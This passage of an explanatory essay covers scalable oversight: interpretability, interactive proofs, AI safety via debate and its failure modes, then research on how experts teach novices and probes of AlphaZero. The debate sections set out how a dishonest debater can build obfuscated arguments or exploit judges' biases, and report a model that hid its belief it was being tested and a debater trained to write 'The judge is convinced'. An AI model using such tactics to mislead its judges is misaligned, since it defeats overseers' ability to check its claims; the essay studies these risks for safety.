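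Lindsey mainly describes a change of plan at Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to understand a network completely by splitting it into interpretable parts and describing how they work together. The team now concentrates on safety work that should be useful within 18 months. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable but is not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Smith and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Neel Nanda co-wrote both that report and the agentic proposal.

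*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do the translation. One copy of a language model turns a list of numbers from inside the network into text. A second copy receives only the text and tries to recover the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so the text has to carry much of the same information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

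The error in the recovered numbers gives some measure of what the text has lost, which partly answers Yampolskiy's complaint that short explanations leave things out. But the training does not explicitly reward faithful or interpretable text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main cases by other methods. Even an accurate description of what a network represents at one moment may not explain why its final answer is right.

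Some researchers are more hopeful about a full account. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of adjustable numbers. If so, the parts of a network are easier to understand than many had feared, but people would still have to work out how billions of them produce one decision.

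Deutsch never promised that explanations would come quickly, so the difficulty of a complete account does not refute him. It does not rule out Kim's approach either, because a good chess coach can teach without anyone having mapped the coach's brain. The person who spent 1,150 years following every multiplication in the network for one position would have learned more chess from an afternoon with the coach.

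## The case that checking can replace understanding

Anyone can confirm that 8,633 is 89 times 97 by doing one multiplication. It doesn't matter how somebody found the factors or whether that person is honest. Some researchers hope people can check answers from much stronger AI systems in the same way. People could then rely on an answer without following the reasoning behind it, so they wouldn't have to settle whether Yampolskiy or Deutsch is right about explanation.

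Many claims, such as "no better school timetable exists", don't come with evidence so easy to check. But since the 1980s, computer scientists have found that a weak checker who asks questions can confirm claims that seem to have no short written proof.

### Convincing someone by answering questions

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier. As Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, the proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover convinces the verifier of a correct result, and sound, meaning that any cheating prover has at most a small probability of convincing the verifier of an incorrect one.

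A well-known example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs match by giving the relabelling. Showing that they don't match looks much harder, since even 20 points can be relabelled in about 2.4 quintillion ways. The verifier can test the claim like this:

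1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It shuffles that graph's labels at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover says which graph it came from, and the verifier compares the answer with the coin.

Suppose one graph is a hexagon and the other is two separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, and every point has two lines, so a verifier who can only count cannot tell them apart. A prover who can see the shapes will always answer correctly. If both graphs were hexagons, a shuffled copy would be equally likely to have come from either, so the prover could only guess and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

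A cheating prover cannot improve those odds by being cleverer, because the shuffled graph contains no information about the coin toss. The test therefore works no matter how much more capable the prover is than the checker.

Adi Shamir later proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out who would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both sides played perfectly. Shamir's method turns the computation into claims about polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at most at *d* points, so checking a random point will probably expose a false claim.

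Shamir's result requires a computation that someone can write down mathematically. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a long legal contract, where only human judgement can determine whether each passage is right. The paper treats that judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works. Shamir's result does not carry over to computations that consult an oracle.

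### Certainty that teaches nothing else

In the graph test, the prover tells an honest verifier only the result of a coin toss the verifier already knew. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff called a proof zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced a convincing record of the conversation without the prover's help. A dishonest verifier might submit some other graph to find out which of the two it matches, so in the full zero-knowledge version the verifier must first show that it knows how it made the graph.

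In another example, the prover claims to have coloured a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. In each round, the prover swaps the three colours at random and covers every country. The verifier picks one border, and the prover uncovers the countries on either side. If no valid colouring exists, at least one border must have the same colour on both sides. On a map with 100 borders, the verifier then has at least a 1% chance of catching the lie in each round, and a cheating prover has less than one chance in a million of passing 1,400 rounds.

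The verifier ends up almost certain that a colouring exists, but has seen only pairs of different colours in random order. It is no closer to colouring the map itself, and will need the prover again for the next map. A verifier can therefore become as confident as anyone likes that a claim is true without understanding why or learning what the prover knows.

### Debate before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second AI system to argue with the first. Both see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

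Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 prime numbers from 1 to 64, when there are 18. So that the judge doesn't have to count them, Alice must split the range in half and say how many primes each half contains. Bob then points to a half she got wrong, and they repeat the process on that half until a single number is left.

| Range | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
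|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 51 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 51 is prime. The judge divides 51 by 3, gets 17, and rules against her. The judge has done only a few additions and one division, and still doesn't know the correct total. Splitting the numbers differently would not have helped Alice, because if a total is wrong, at least one of its halves must be wrong too. A dispute about the numbers up to a billion would take only 30 splits.

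Irving and colleagues also worked out how much such a judge could decide in theory. They replaced the human with a fast algorithm *H*, which outputs 1 if it accepts an argument about a question *q*. When Alice speaks alone, she wins if *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1 for some statement *x*. When Bob can reply, she needs an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every reply *y*. Longer debates add further layers of "for some" and "for every". If their length can grow with the size of the question, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE. Shamir's single prover can handle the same class, but Chen and colleagues point out that the debate result still holds when the computation relies on an oracle such as human judgement.

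A debate follows only one line of argument out of a vast number. Irving and colleagues compare this to a game of Go, where a novice who cannot assess a single move can still count the final score. Likewise, if two perfect players played out the 549-move chess win that nobody can explain, a judge who knew only the rules would recognise checkmate at the end. The game would be good evidence that the starting position is a win, provided the defender tried to avoid losing.

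Debate also offers an answer to Yudkowsky, who doubts that people can check a stronger mind's plans. An equally strong opponent would search for the flaws, so the judge would not have to find them alone. The proposal depends on it being "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting.

They also worried whether people could follow the debates. Two systems arguing over a proof thousands of pages long might narrow their dispute to whether one statement about "free functors" follows from three others. A judge who knows none of the terms may still see that it does, just as anyone can see that if all florps are green and this is a florp, then this is green. Irving and colleagues expected readers to find this procedure unsettling, since a debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but has a hidden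 flaw.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In the debate about primes, Bob knew which half of each range was wrong. The 2018 result assumes that debaters have such knowledge because their computing power is unlimited. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a manageable amount of computation. But debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, and it may be enormously long.

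*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what can go wrong when debaters don't write out every step of an argument. In tests of debate with people, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but no known method can factor numbers this large quickly on an ordinary computer. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She splits the possible factors up to its square root into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong, but he would have to factor the number to know which range to dispute. Each range he disputes is split again, so if he guesses, he will need to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row.

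Bob can offer a proof that the fast test works, but Alice can reply that it must contain a mistake, although she can't say where. The judge now hears the same complaint from both sides. Every step of Bob's argument will pass a check, and so will nearly every step of Alice's. If one step in 10,000 is false, a judge who checks 100 at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool a judge, because the judge might accept that finding factors is hard and checking the proof is much easier. But they found a general method that works for more ordinary questions. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues from that claim, then repeats the process. After ten such claims, about five will be false if the answer is wrong,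 and the debater won't know which.

The problem is most serious for tacit knowledge. Barnes and Christiano argued that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they could not write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence may come from concepts and instincts built up through experience. If they have to replace these with a long chain of simple steps, they may no longer be able to tell which step is wrong. Some knowledge that is hard to explain may therefore also be hard to check.

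### Putting a probability on each part

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) is the main reply. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, now estimates the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice picks a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and they then break that part down in the same way. Alice scores if Bob's new estimates contradict his old ones in the direction she predicted. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

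Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into 100 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these claims is false, but not which one, so he rates each as 99% likely to be true and her overall claim as false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so whichever range she picks, her claim about it is probably true and Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point. She therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw neither can find.

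An honest Alice now has a harder task, because Bob can damage a sound argument by giving many of its parts low probabilities. The guarantee that she can win assumes that she can answer every question that arises when she breaks her claim down, and that her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each part has at most an *ε* probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* probability of changing. A smaller *ρ* means a sturdier argument.

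*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that counts as true if most of the papers on a topic correctly support it. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers do, the claim is false only if at least 17 of those 66 are bad, so *ρ* is just under 4. If she says that only 50 do, a single bad paper would make the claim false, so *ρ* is 50. A chain of 50 steps that must all be right also has a *ρ* of 50. Long mathematical proofs therefore do badly on this measure, though computers can check them if someone writes them in a formal language such as Lean.

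Stability matters only for accepting true claims. The protocol cautiously rejects all unstable arguments, including correct ones, because it cannot distinguish those from obfuscated ones.

The guarantee also has practical weaknesses. The bound on Bob's computing effort grows roughly eightfold with each extra part in a split. An honest Alice's guaranteed reward is only 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of rounds. With *ρ* = 4 and ten rounds, that is about one four-millionth of a point, which training noise could easily hide. The original main theorem also contained an error, which three researchers who later joined the project corrected by changing the definition of stability.

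Li and colleagues have since designed a simpler protocol. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses, or picks one of her claims at random to examine. With 66 supporting papers, a random pick has about a one in four chance of catching a lie. If papers rest on other papers in the same way, five levels deep, there are about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom, yet about 3,000 runs would give Bob a 95% chance of exposing Alice. Honesty is the best strategy on each question under this protocol, while the 2025 guarantee holds only on average.

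Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. To handle more delicate arguments, researchers would have to use some knowledge of how people judge.

### Doing without an honest opponent

Debate assumes that the two systems are equally able and that one of them tells the truth. Chen and colleagues showed that a single untrusted prover can be enough if the result is robust, meaning that it would not change if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it were wrong. The verifier can then check a random sample of those judgements. If a false result requires at least 5% of them to be wrong, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding a wrong one.

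Guan and colleagues greatly reduced the work this takes by using people's ability to rewind a model. A person can save the model's state, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask something else, so the model cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first. In a test with a small image classifier in place of a human judge, the verifier consulted the classifier about 76 times to check a computation that used it 67 million times. The verifier's chance of accepting a wrong result was less than one in a trillion. This guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that rewinding does not erase.

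### How much a judge must read, and get right

A judge may need to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this with debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide correctly. Suppose Alice carries out a computation with a million logical operations and writes down every result. If Bob thinks she is wrong, he points to one faulty operation. The judge needs 20 bits to read its location and three more to read its two inputs and Alice's output, for a total of 23. For a billion operations, the total is 33.

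These figures are for all-powerful debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake. They also measure how much the judge reads, not how hard that material is to assess. One logical operation is easy to check, but a debate about a contract might depend on a sentence that lawyers would argue over for days.

Exposing a flaw also helps only if the judge recognises it, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out. Many people would guess that 51 is prime. A judge who makes only that mistake classifies 63 of the numbers from 1 to 64 correctly, but Alice can still win with her false total because she can choose 51 as the extra prime. Bob could correct this judge by mentioning that 3 times 17 is 51, but a deep-seated prejudice would be harder to correct in one sentence.

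Debaters may find such weaknesses even if no one intends it, because training rewards whatever wins. In one experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model that argued without an opponent learned to write remarks such as "The judge is convinced".

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata have shown in theory that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). If three judges are each independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and a debater who knows which questions the judges get wrong can try to steer every debate towards those questions.

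## How well human experts teach novices

Human experts are a natural first source of evidence about teaching across a capability gap. They speak the learner's language and were once beginners themselves, and most of them want the learner to succeed. If they still fail to teach what they know, the reason can't be that they think in an alien way or intend to deceive.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic reason to expect experts to struggle to teach what they know. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but usually can't say how. Polanyi had earlier worked out a rule that cyclists follow to stay upright, though hardly any of them know it. When the bicycle tips, they steer towards that side, and for a given tilt, the sharpness of the turn varies inversely with the square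 of their speed.

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that the term "tacit knowledge" covers three things. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could say but don't, perhaps because they are guarding a secret or don't realise that the listener needs to hear it. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body. Collins thought the only reason people can't ride a bicycle by following Polanyi's rule for balancing is that their brains are too slow, and that they could do it in very weak gravity, where the bicycle would fall slowly. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. For example, cycling through city traffic depends on local habits about who gives way, which newcomers have to pick up by riding among the people who share them.

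Relational knowledge, which could be put into words but hasn't been, can seem mysterious. In the early 1970s Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. No laboratory managed it from written instructions alone, and those that succeeded had been in personal contact with people whose lasers worked. One of the electrical leads had to be short, and some successful builders had made it short without knowing that it mattered. They could easily have described its length, but they had no reason to mention it.

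### Why experts misjudge beginners

In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a psychology student at Stanford, asked some people to tap out the rhythm of a well-known song, such as "Happy Birthday", and others to guess the song. Listeners named 3 of 120 songs (2.5%), according to the University of Arizona's *The Curse of Knowledge* (2019). The tappers had expected about half of the listeners to succeed, according to an account quoted in the blog post *Things of Interest and Fascination* (2006).

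The listener hears only a series of knocks, without the melody the tapper hears in their head. The tappers had more information than the listeners, not more musical skill, and could have shared it by humming. The low score is therefore weak evidence about whether skill can be taught. The tappers' confidence is more relevant because it shows the curse of knowledge, the tendency of those who know something to misjudge what it is like not to know it. *Political polarization* lists workplace examples, including doctors who overestimate what patients know about medicine and safety inspectors who wrongly assume that site supervisors know the best practices.

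Another difficulty in teaching is that experts often see a problem differently from novices. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes an experiment in which a chess master, a good club player and a novice looked at a position from a game for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it. On the first attempt the master placed 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the novice 4. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, each player placed only two or three correctly. The master's advantage came from recognising familiar groups of pieces, which the novice saw one by one, rather than from a better memory in general.

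When researchers asked people to sort physics problems by how they would solve them, experts grouped together problems that depend on the conservation of energy, while novices grouped together problems with a sloping surface in the picture. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who studied how chess masters think, concluded that experienced players immediately see things they once had to work out.

Teachers who see an answer immediately can easily forget that novices have to work it out. Educational researchers call this an expert blind spot. In *The curse of expertise*, Pamela Hinds (1999) asked people to predict how novices would perform. Experts underestimated how many errors novices would make and how long they would take, according to the consultancy site Think Insights. Hinds also found that people with intermediate skill tended to predict more accurately than the experts.

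Experts might correct these mistakes if learners complained, but many learners don't. Think Insights points out that junior staff hesitate to tell a senior colleague that an instruction made no sense, because they fear looking unprepared. The expert then assumes they understood.

### What surgeons leave out

In surgery, researchers can study more directly what experts fail to say, by comparing a lesson with a list of what the operation requires. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers. The researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible while a junior doctor with little experience of the procedure watched.

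An investigator then interviewed the surgeons using cognitive task analysis, a method of questioning experts step by step about what they do, what they look for and how they decide. The researchers used the interviews to list 26 essential steps and 16 decisions, such as how hard the doctor can push without causing harm, and checked each filmed lesson against the list.

| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained well enough to show how | Decisions described |
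|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Even the most thorough surgeon left out more than half of the decisions. The researchers also asked the surgeons to describe the whole procedure afterwards and add anything they had missed, so the surgeons were not simply sparing a beginner the details.

Other operations give similar results. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a temporary tube into the main artery of the thigh. Surgeons describing the procedure unaided left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions, a figure that covers only decisions and not everything they knew. The researchers interviewed one of the ten, picked at random, and got a much more complete description than the others had given, though a single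 interview is weak evidence for the method.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measures what three experts left out when they taught an emergency operation that opens the airway through the neck. On average, they omitted 71% of the relevant clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. In later interviews, they described 44% of all the items on the study's list without prompting and 66% with prompting.

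Sullivan and colleagues attribute these omissions to practice, arguing that surgeons lose conscious access to their decisions as a skill becomes automatic. But the colonoscopy list came from the same three surgeons, so between them they could state every decision on it once asked the right questions. Much of what they left out was therefore relational tacit knowledge.

These percentages count only the omissions that somebody eventually put into words. If a surgeon responds to a slight change in resistance that nobody can describe, that cue will not appear on any list, and the lesson will look more complete than it was. The lists could also be wrong. Sullivan and colleagues had no agreed standard for colonoscopy to compare theirs with, and only one person analysed the interviews.

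Filling the gaps takes a lot of work. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours analysing this one procedure. They cite two randomised studies in which surgical trainees learned more from a course based on such interviews. Studies in other fields have also found large average benefits, although these vary widely with the setting and the way the analysts work. Most research of this kind relies on a handful of experts, but *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, by Militello, Salwei and colleagues, describes a version of the method for a study in which 102 anaesthetists worked through simulated emergencies.

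### When a beginner is the better teacher

If experts forget what beginners find difficult, a learner might do better with someone only slightly ahead, an arrangement known as near-peer teaching. *Bothered by Abstraction* (Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer, 2001) tested this idea. In the first study, experts and beginners gave novices instructions for wiring an electronic circuit. The experts used more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones. For instance, an expert might explain what a switch does, while a beginner would say which two points to connect.

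In the second study by Hinds and colleagues, novices taught by beginners did better on the wiring task and reported fewer problems with the instructions. But when the novices moved on to a different circuit task, those taught by experts did better. The researchers think the experts' abstract ideas helped these novices apply what they had learned to the new task.

The experts were the better teachers when judged by how well their pupils applied what they had learned to new tasks. Reporting only the first half of the result leaves this out and makes experts look unable to teach. The beginners' pupils may only have had good directions for one circuit. The choice of teacher depends on whether the learner needs to complete a task now or handle different ones later, and a similar choice arises when language models teach weaker models. The result deserves caution because it comes from one type of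 task and does not seem to have been replicated on a large scale in recent years.

Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022), in *Tips From the Top*, asked a related question on a much larger scale, with 8,693 participants across their studies. Most played Word Scramble, in which players have 60 seconds to find words in a grid of letters. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice*, 100 people played six rounds and then wrote advice for future players. The researchers randomly assigned another 2,085 people to receive advice or not. Those who received advice played one round, read the advice of a randomly chosen adviser and played five more.

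Players did better after reading advice, but advice from the best performers helped no more than advice from the rest. A version with darts gave a similar result. The best performers still believed their advice was the best, and readers agreed, even though they knew nothing about who had written it.

To find out why, two assistants rated the advice on seven qualities, including how authoritative, articulate and obvious it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful readers found the advice. Top performers made more suggestions, but more suggestions did not lead to higher scores. Levari and colleagues propose that skilled players may leave out basics they no longer think about, may not be good at explaining, or may give more advice than anyone can use at once.

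Young (2022), in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*, points out that readers might have benefited from the extra suggestions if they had had more time to absorb them. Young also notes that the study concerned advice on how to do something. A successful investor who can't teach investing may still know which shares to buy. The study was also limited by a small capability gap. The best performers were only the best of 100 people at a simple word game, whereas surgeons and chess masters take years to acquire most of what they know.

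Good advice also doesn't help a learner who ignores it. In *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024) asked players at chess tournaments to assess positions from past games, then let them revise their assessments after advice from a stronger or weaker player. Good advice could have narrowed the gap between strong and weak players but didn't, partly because the players ignored too much of it. The weaker players lost the most by sticking to their first idea. They could have copied a better assessment without understanding it, so the problem was that the advice didn't convince them.

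### A one-minute lesson in sexing chicks

Egg producers want to separate male from female chicks soon after hatching so they don't pay to feed birds that will never lay. The obvious signs, such as a rooster's comb, take about a month to appear. Professional sexers therefore squeeze open the vent under the tail and look at the bead, a bump about the size of a pinhead. They can sort 1,000 chicks an hour and are right more than 98% of the time.

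Philosophers and psychologists often treat chicken sexing as a perfect example of knowledge that nobody can explain. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that in many cases sexers say they have no idea how they decide. Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday* quotes a sexer from Horsey's paper: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

The psychologist Irving Biederman had studied a set of published photographs of chicks' vents on and off for almost twenty years without working out how to tell the sexes apart. Then he read about Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. Biederman and Shiffrar watched Carlson at work and asked him to circle the important area in each photograph (*Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, 1987). When they compared the circled areas, they saw that the male's bead bulges outwards, while the female's is flat or curves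 inwards. They showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, and he agreed it was a reliable sign.

Biederman and Shiffrar put this on a single sheet of instructions with simple drawings. They explained how to find the bead and that it tends to look round in males, like a ball or a watermelon, and pointed or flat in females. The sheet took about a minute to read.

They tested it on students and university staff who knew nothing about chicks. Each person sorted 18 photographs, half of them male, without finding out which answers were right. They got 60.5% right at first, when guessing would give 50%. Those who then read the sheet got 84% right on their second attempt. A comparison group without instructions fell from 59% to 54%. Five professionals with an average of 24 years' experience scored 72%.

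The instructed novices also made much the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on the 18 pictures rose from 0.21 before the instructions to 0.82 afterwards, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The novices had apparently learned to use much of the information the professionals used.

The lesson worked partly because people learned where to look. To an untrained eye, a chick's vent is a confusing set of folds, and nothing marks the bead as important. People also learned to look for a difference that human vision handles well. A bulge looks like a bulge from almost any angle, whereas an object's apparent length changes as it turns. Biederman and Shiffrar note that people easily distinguish curved from straight but are slow and inaccurate at judging how curved something is.

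None of the five professionals could remember seeing such a drawing during training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked their work, and they talked about memorising "types". One sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were over a thousand. But some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". Much of this famous example of tacit knowledge was relational, though it was two outsiders who turned it into a lesson.

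After a minute's reading, the novices still lacked skills that professionals use at work. The photographs came from a collection of rare and difficult types, which lowered the professionals' scores. Adjusted for how often each type occurs, the professionals' score rises to 84% and the instructed novices' to 90%. The professionals are still far more accurate than that at work, probably because the test gave them only pictures. With a live chick, a sexer can press and release the bead to see its shape change. The novices had not learned to do that or to open the vent without injuring the bird, and they had not had to decide in half a second.

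The difference between 90% accuracy and a professional's could decide whether a sexer made or lost money. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers a cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so they broke even at about 97%. A sexer would have earned about 78 cents per hundred birds at 99.4%, the average of the best rates the professionals reported, but lost about $2.60 at the instructed novices' 90%.

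The professionals said they took about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy and more than three years to reach their best. They spent much of the later time learning types so rare that a sexer might wait months to see enough of them. Biederman and Shiffrar suggested that an album with the important features marked would let trainees learn these types much faster, but they did not test this.

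### Whether teachers rely too much on themselves

The usual explanation of the curse of knowledge is that people can't set their own knowledge aside when they imagine what others know. Warnings, rewards and instructions to take the other person's point of view have done little to help. *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) reviews these attempts and proposes instead that people lack good evidence about what others know.

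In one study, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions, saw the correct answers and estimated how many other students would know each one without studying. They repeated this twice with the same questions, and their own scores rose from 43% to 88%. A separate group of 100 students had already answered the questions without studying and averaged 44%. The first group's estimates of how others would do rose from 53% to 57%. The students also became slightly worse at telling which questions were hard for others, as the correlation between their estimates and the true difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

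At first, learners who have to search for an answer, or can't find it, can guess that others will struggle too. After two rounds of study, they answer almost every question quickly, so neither their success nor their speed helps much in predicting how other people would do. Tullis and Feder found that students relied on these two signs less and less, and that their reliance fell even faster than the signs' usefulness. But the students had nothing better to use, so their estimates became more erratic.

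Knowing the answers could also help. In a second experiment, students saw the answers to only half of the questions, and they judged the difficulty of those questions better than that of the rest. Presumably students could infer from an obscure answer that a question was hard.

The final experiment tested the explanation directly. Tullis and Feder had 352 people study some answers up to three times and others not at all. One group answered each question just before estimating how many others would know it, which drew attention to their own knowledge. The other group made all their estimates before answering any questions. As expected, the second group relied less on their own knowledge, but they were no better at ranking the questions by difficulty (the correlations were 0.48 and 0.47).

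This is good evidence that telling teachers to forget what they know won't make them understand their pupils, but it doesn't show that relying on one's own knowledge is harmless. The people who estimated first still gave their own performance a weight of 0.48 on the researchers' scale, when about 0.35 would have matched its value as a guide, so a larger reduction might have helped. The conclusion about missing evidence also applies only to ranking questions by difficulty. Tullis and Feder say they cannot tell from their data why people overestimate how much others know overall, and in this experiment the overestimates grew in both groups as people studied more.

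Trivia also probably makes the problem look milder than it is with expertise. The students could remember learning the answers a few minutes earlier, so they could tell what others wouldn't know. A surgeon who learned to judge resistance twenty years ago may not remember a time when it wasn't obvious.

### The gap, the knowledge or the teacher

The size of the capability gap doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to teaching. If it were, the most skilled people should be the worst teachers, but in the word game the best players' advice was no worse than anyone else's, and in the wiring study the experts' pupils did better on a new task. Carlson had 50 years of experience, yet a one-minute lesson conveyed the most useful part of what he saw. However, none of these studies varied only the gap, so they can't rule out that a wider gap makes teaching harder.

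The form of the knowledge more clearly affects how easily it can be taught. Biederman and Shiffrar give another example in which one sentence was enough. In drawings of seven tanks, the tanks of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact all had turrets with a completely rounded rear, and the NATO tanks did not. A reader who knows this can sort all seven at once. But Biederman and Shiffrar warn that rules combining several features, such as six wheels on the ground and a curved hatch cover, are extraordinarily hard to learn. Where no single contrast exists, learners probably need to compare many examples. They also need practice handling live chicks, which drawings can't replace.

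The teacher's idea of what the learner knows seems to matter at least as much, since the surgeons left out many things they could have said. *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)*, a blog post on research into instruction, notes that information a novice needs may be redundant for someone who knows more. A teacher who misjudges the learner can therefore explain too much as well as too little.

*Remembering others' knowledge* summarises research that found people are especially likely to assume that someone they don't know well shares their knowledge. If Tullis and Feder are right that teachers lack evidence about learners, the obvious remedy is to let the learner try something and watch what goes wrong. Many of the teachers in these studies had little chance to do this. The tappers could only tap, the word-game players wrote their advice for strangers, and the junior doctors watched the colonoscopy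 without taking part. An ordinary tutor who can see a pupil's mistakes might do much better.

Even a teacher who understood the learner perfectly would have to build the lesson on something the learner can already perceive or understand. The lesson about chicks used the difference between round and flat, which anyone can see. If Carlson had relied on a difference other people couldn't see, they could have looked at his circles for years and learned nothing.

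## Teaching chess players what engines know

Chess engines recommend moves without giving reasons. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes an interview in which the five-time world champion Viswanathan Anand said that players can still disagree with an engine but "have lost the ability to explain why".

An engine might also choose moves for reasons that players wouldn't recognise. AlphaZero, for example, was trained without human games, so its network would not necessarily contain familiar ideas.

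### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to search AlphaZero's network for human ideas. A probe is a simple formula for recovering an idea from the numbers at one layer of a network. To test for having both bishops, for example, the researchers ran the network on tens of thousands of positions from human games and recorded its internal numbers. They looked for a weighted sum of those numbers that was high when the player to move had both bishops and low otherwise. If the formula also works on new positions, that layer holds the information in an easily readable form.

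The researchers used probes to look for the parts of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and more than 100 ideas they had programmed themselves, at every layer of the network and at many stages of its training. The probes could recover many of these ideas, at least in part. For many ideas, the probes did badly until about step 32,000 of the network's million training steps, then improved quickly.

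This is evidence against the view that a superhuman network must be entirely alien, which is roughly what Yudkowsky expects of language models. But AlphaZero did not simply converge on human ideas. As it became stronger, the probes got worse at recovering Stockfish's measure of threats, and after about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's count of material also became harder to predict from the later layers.

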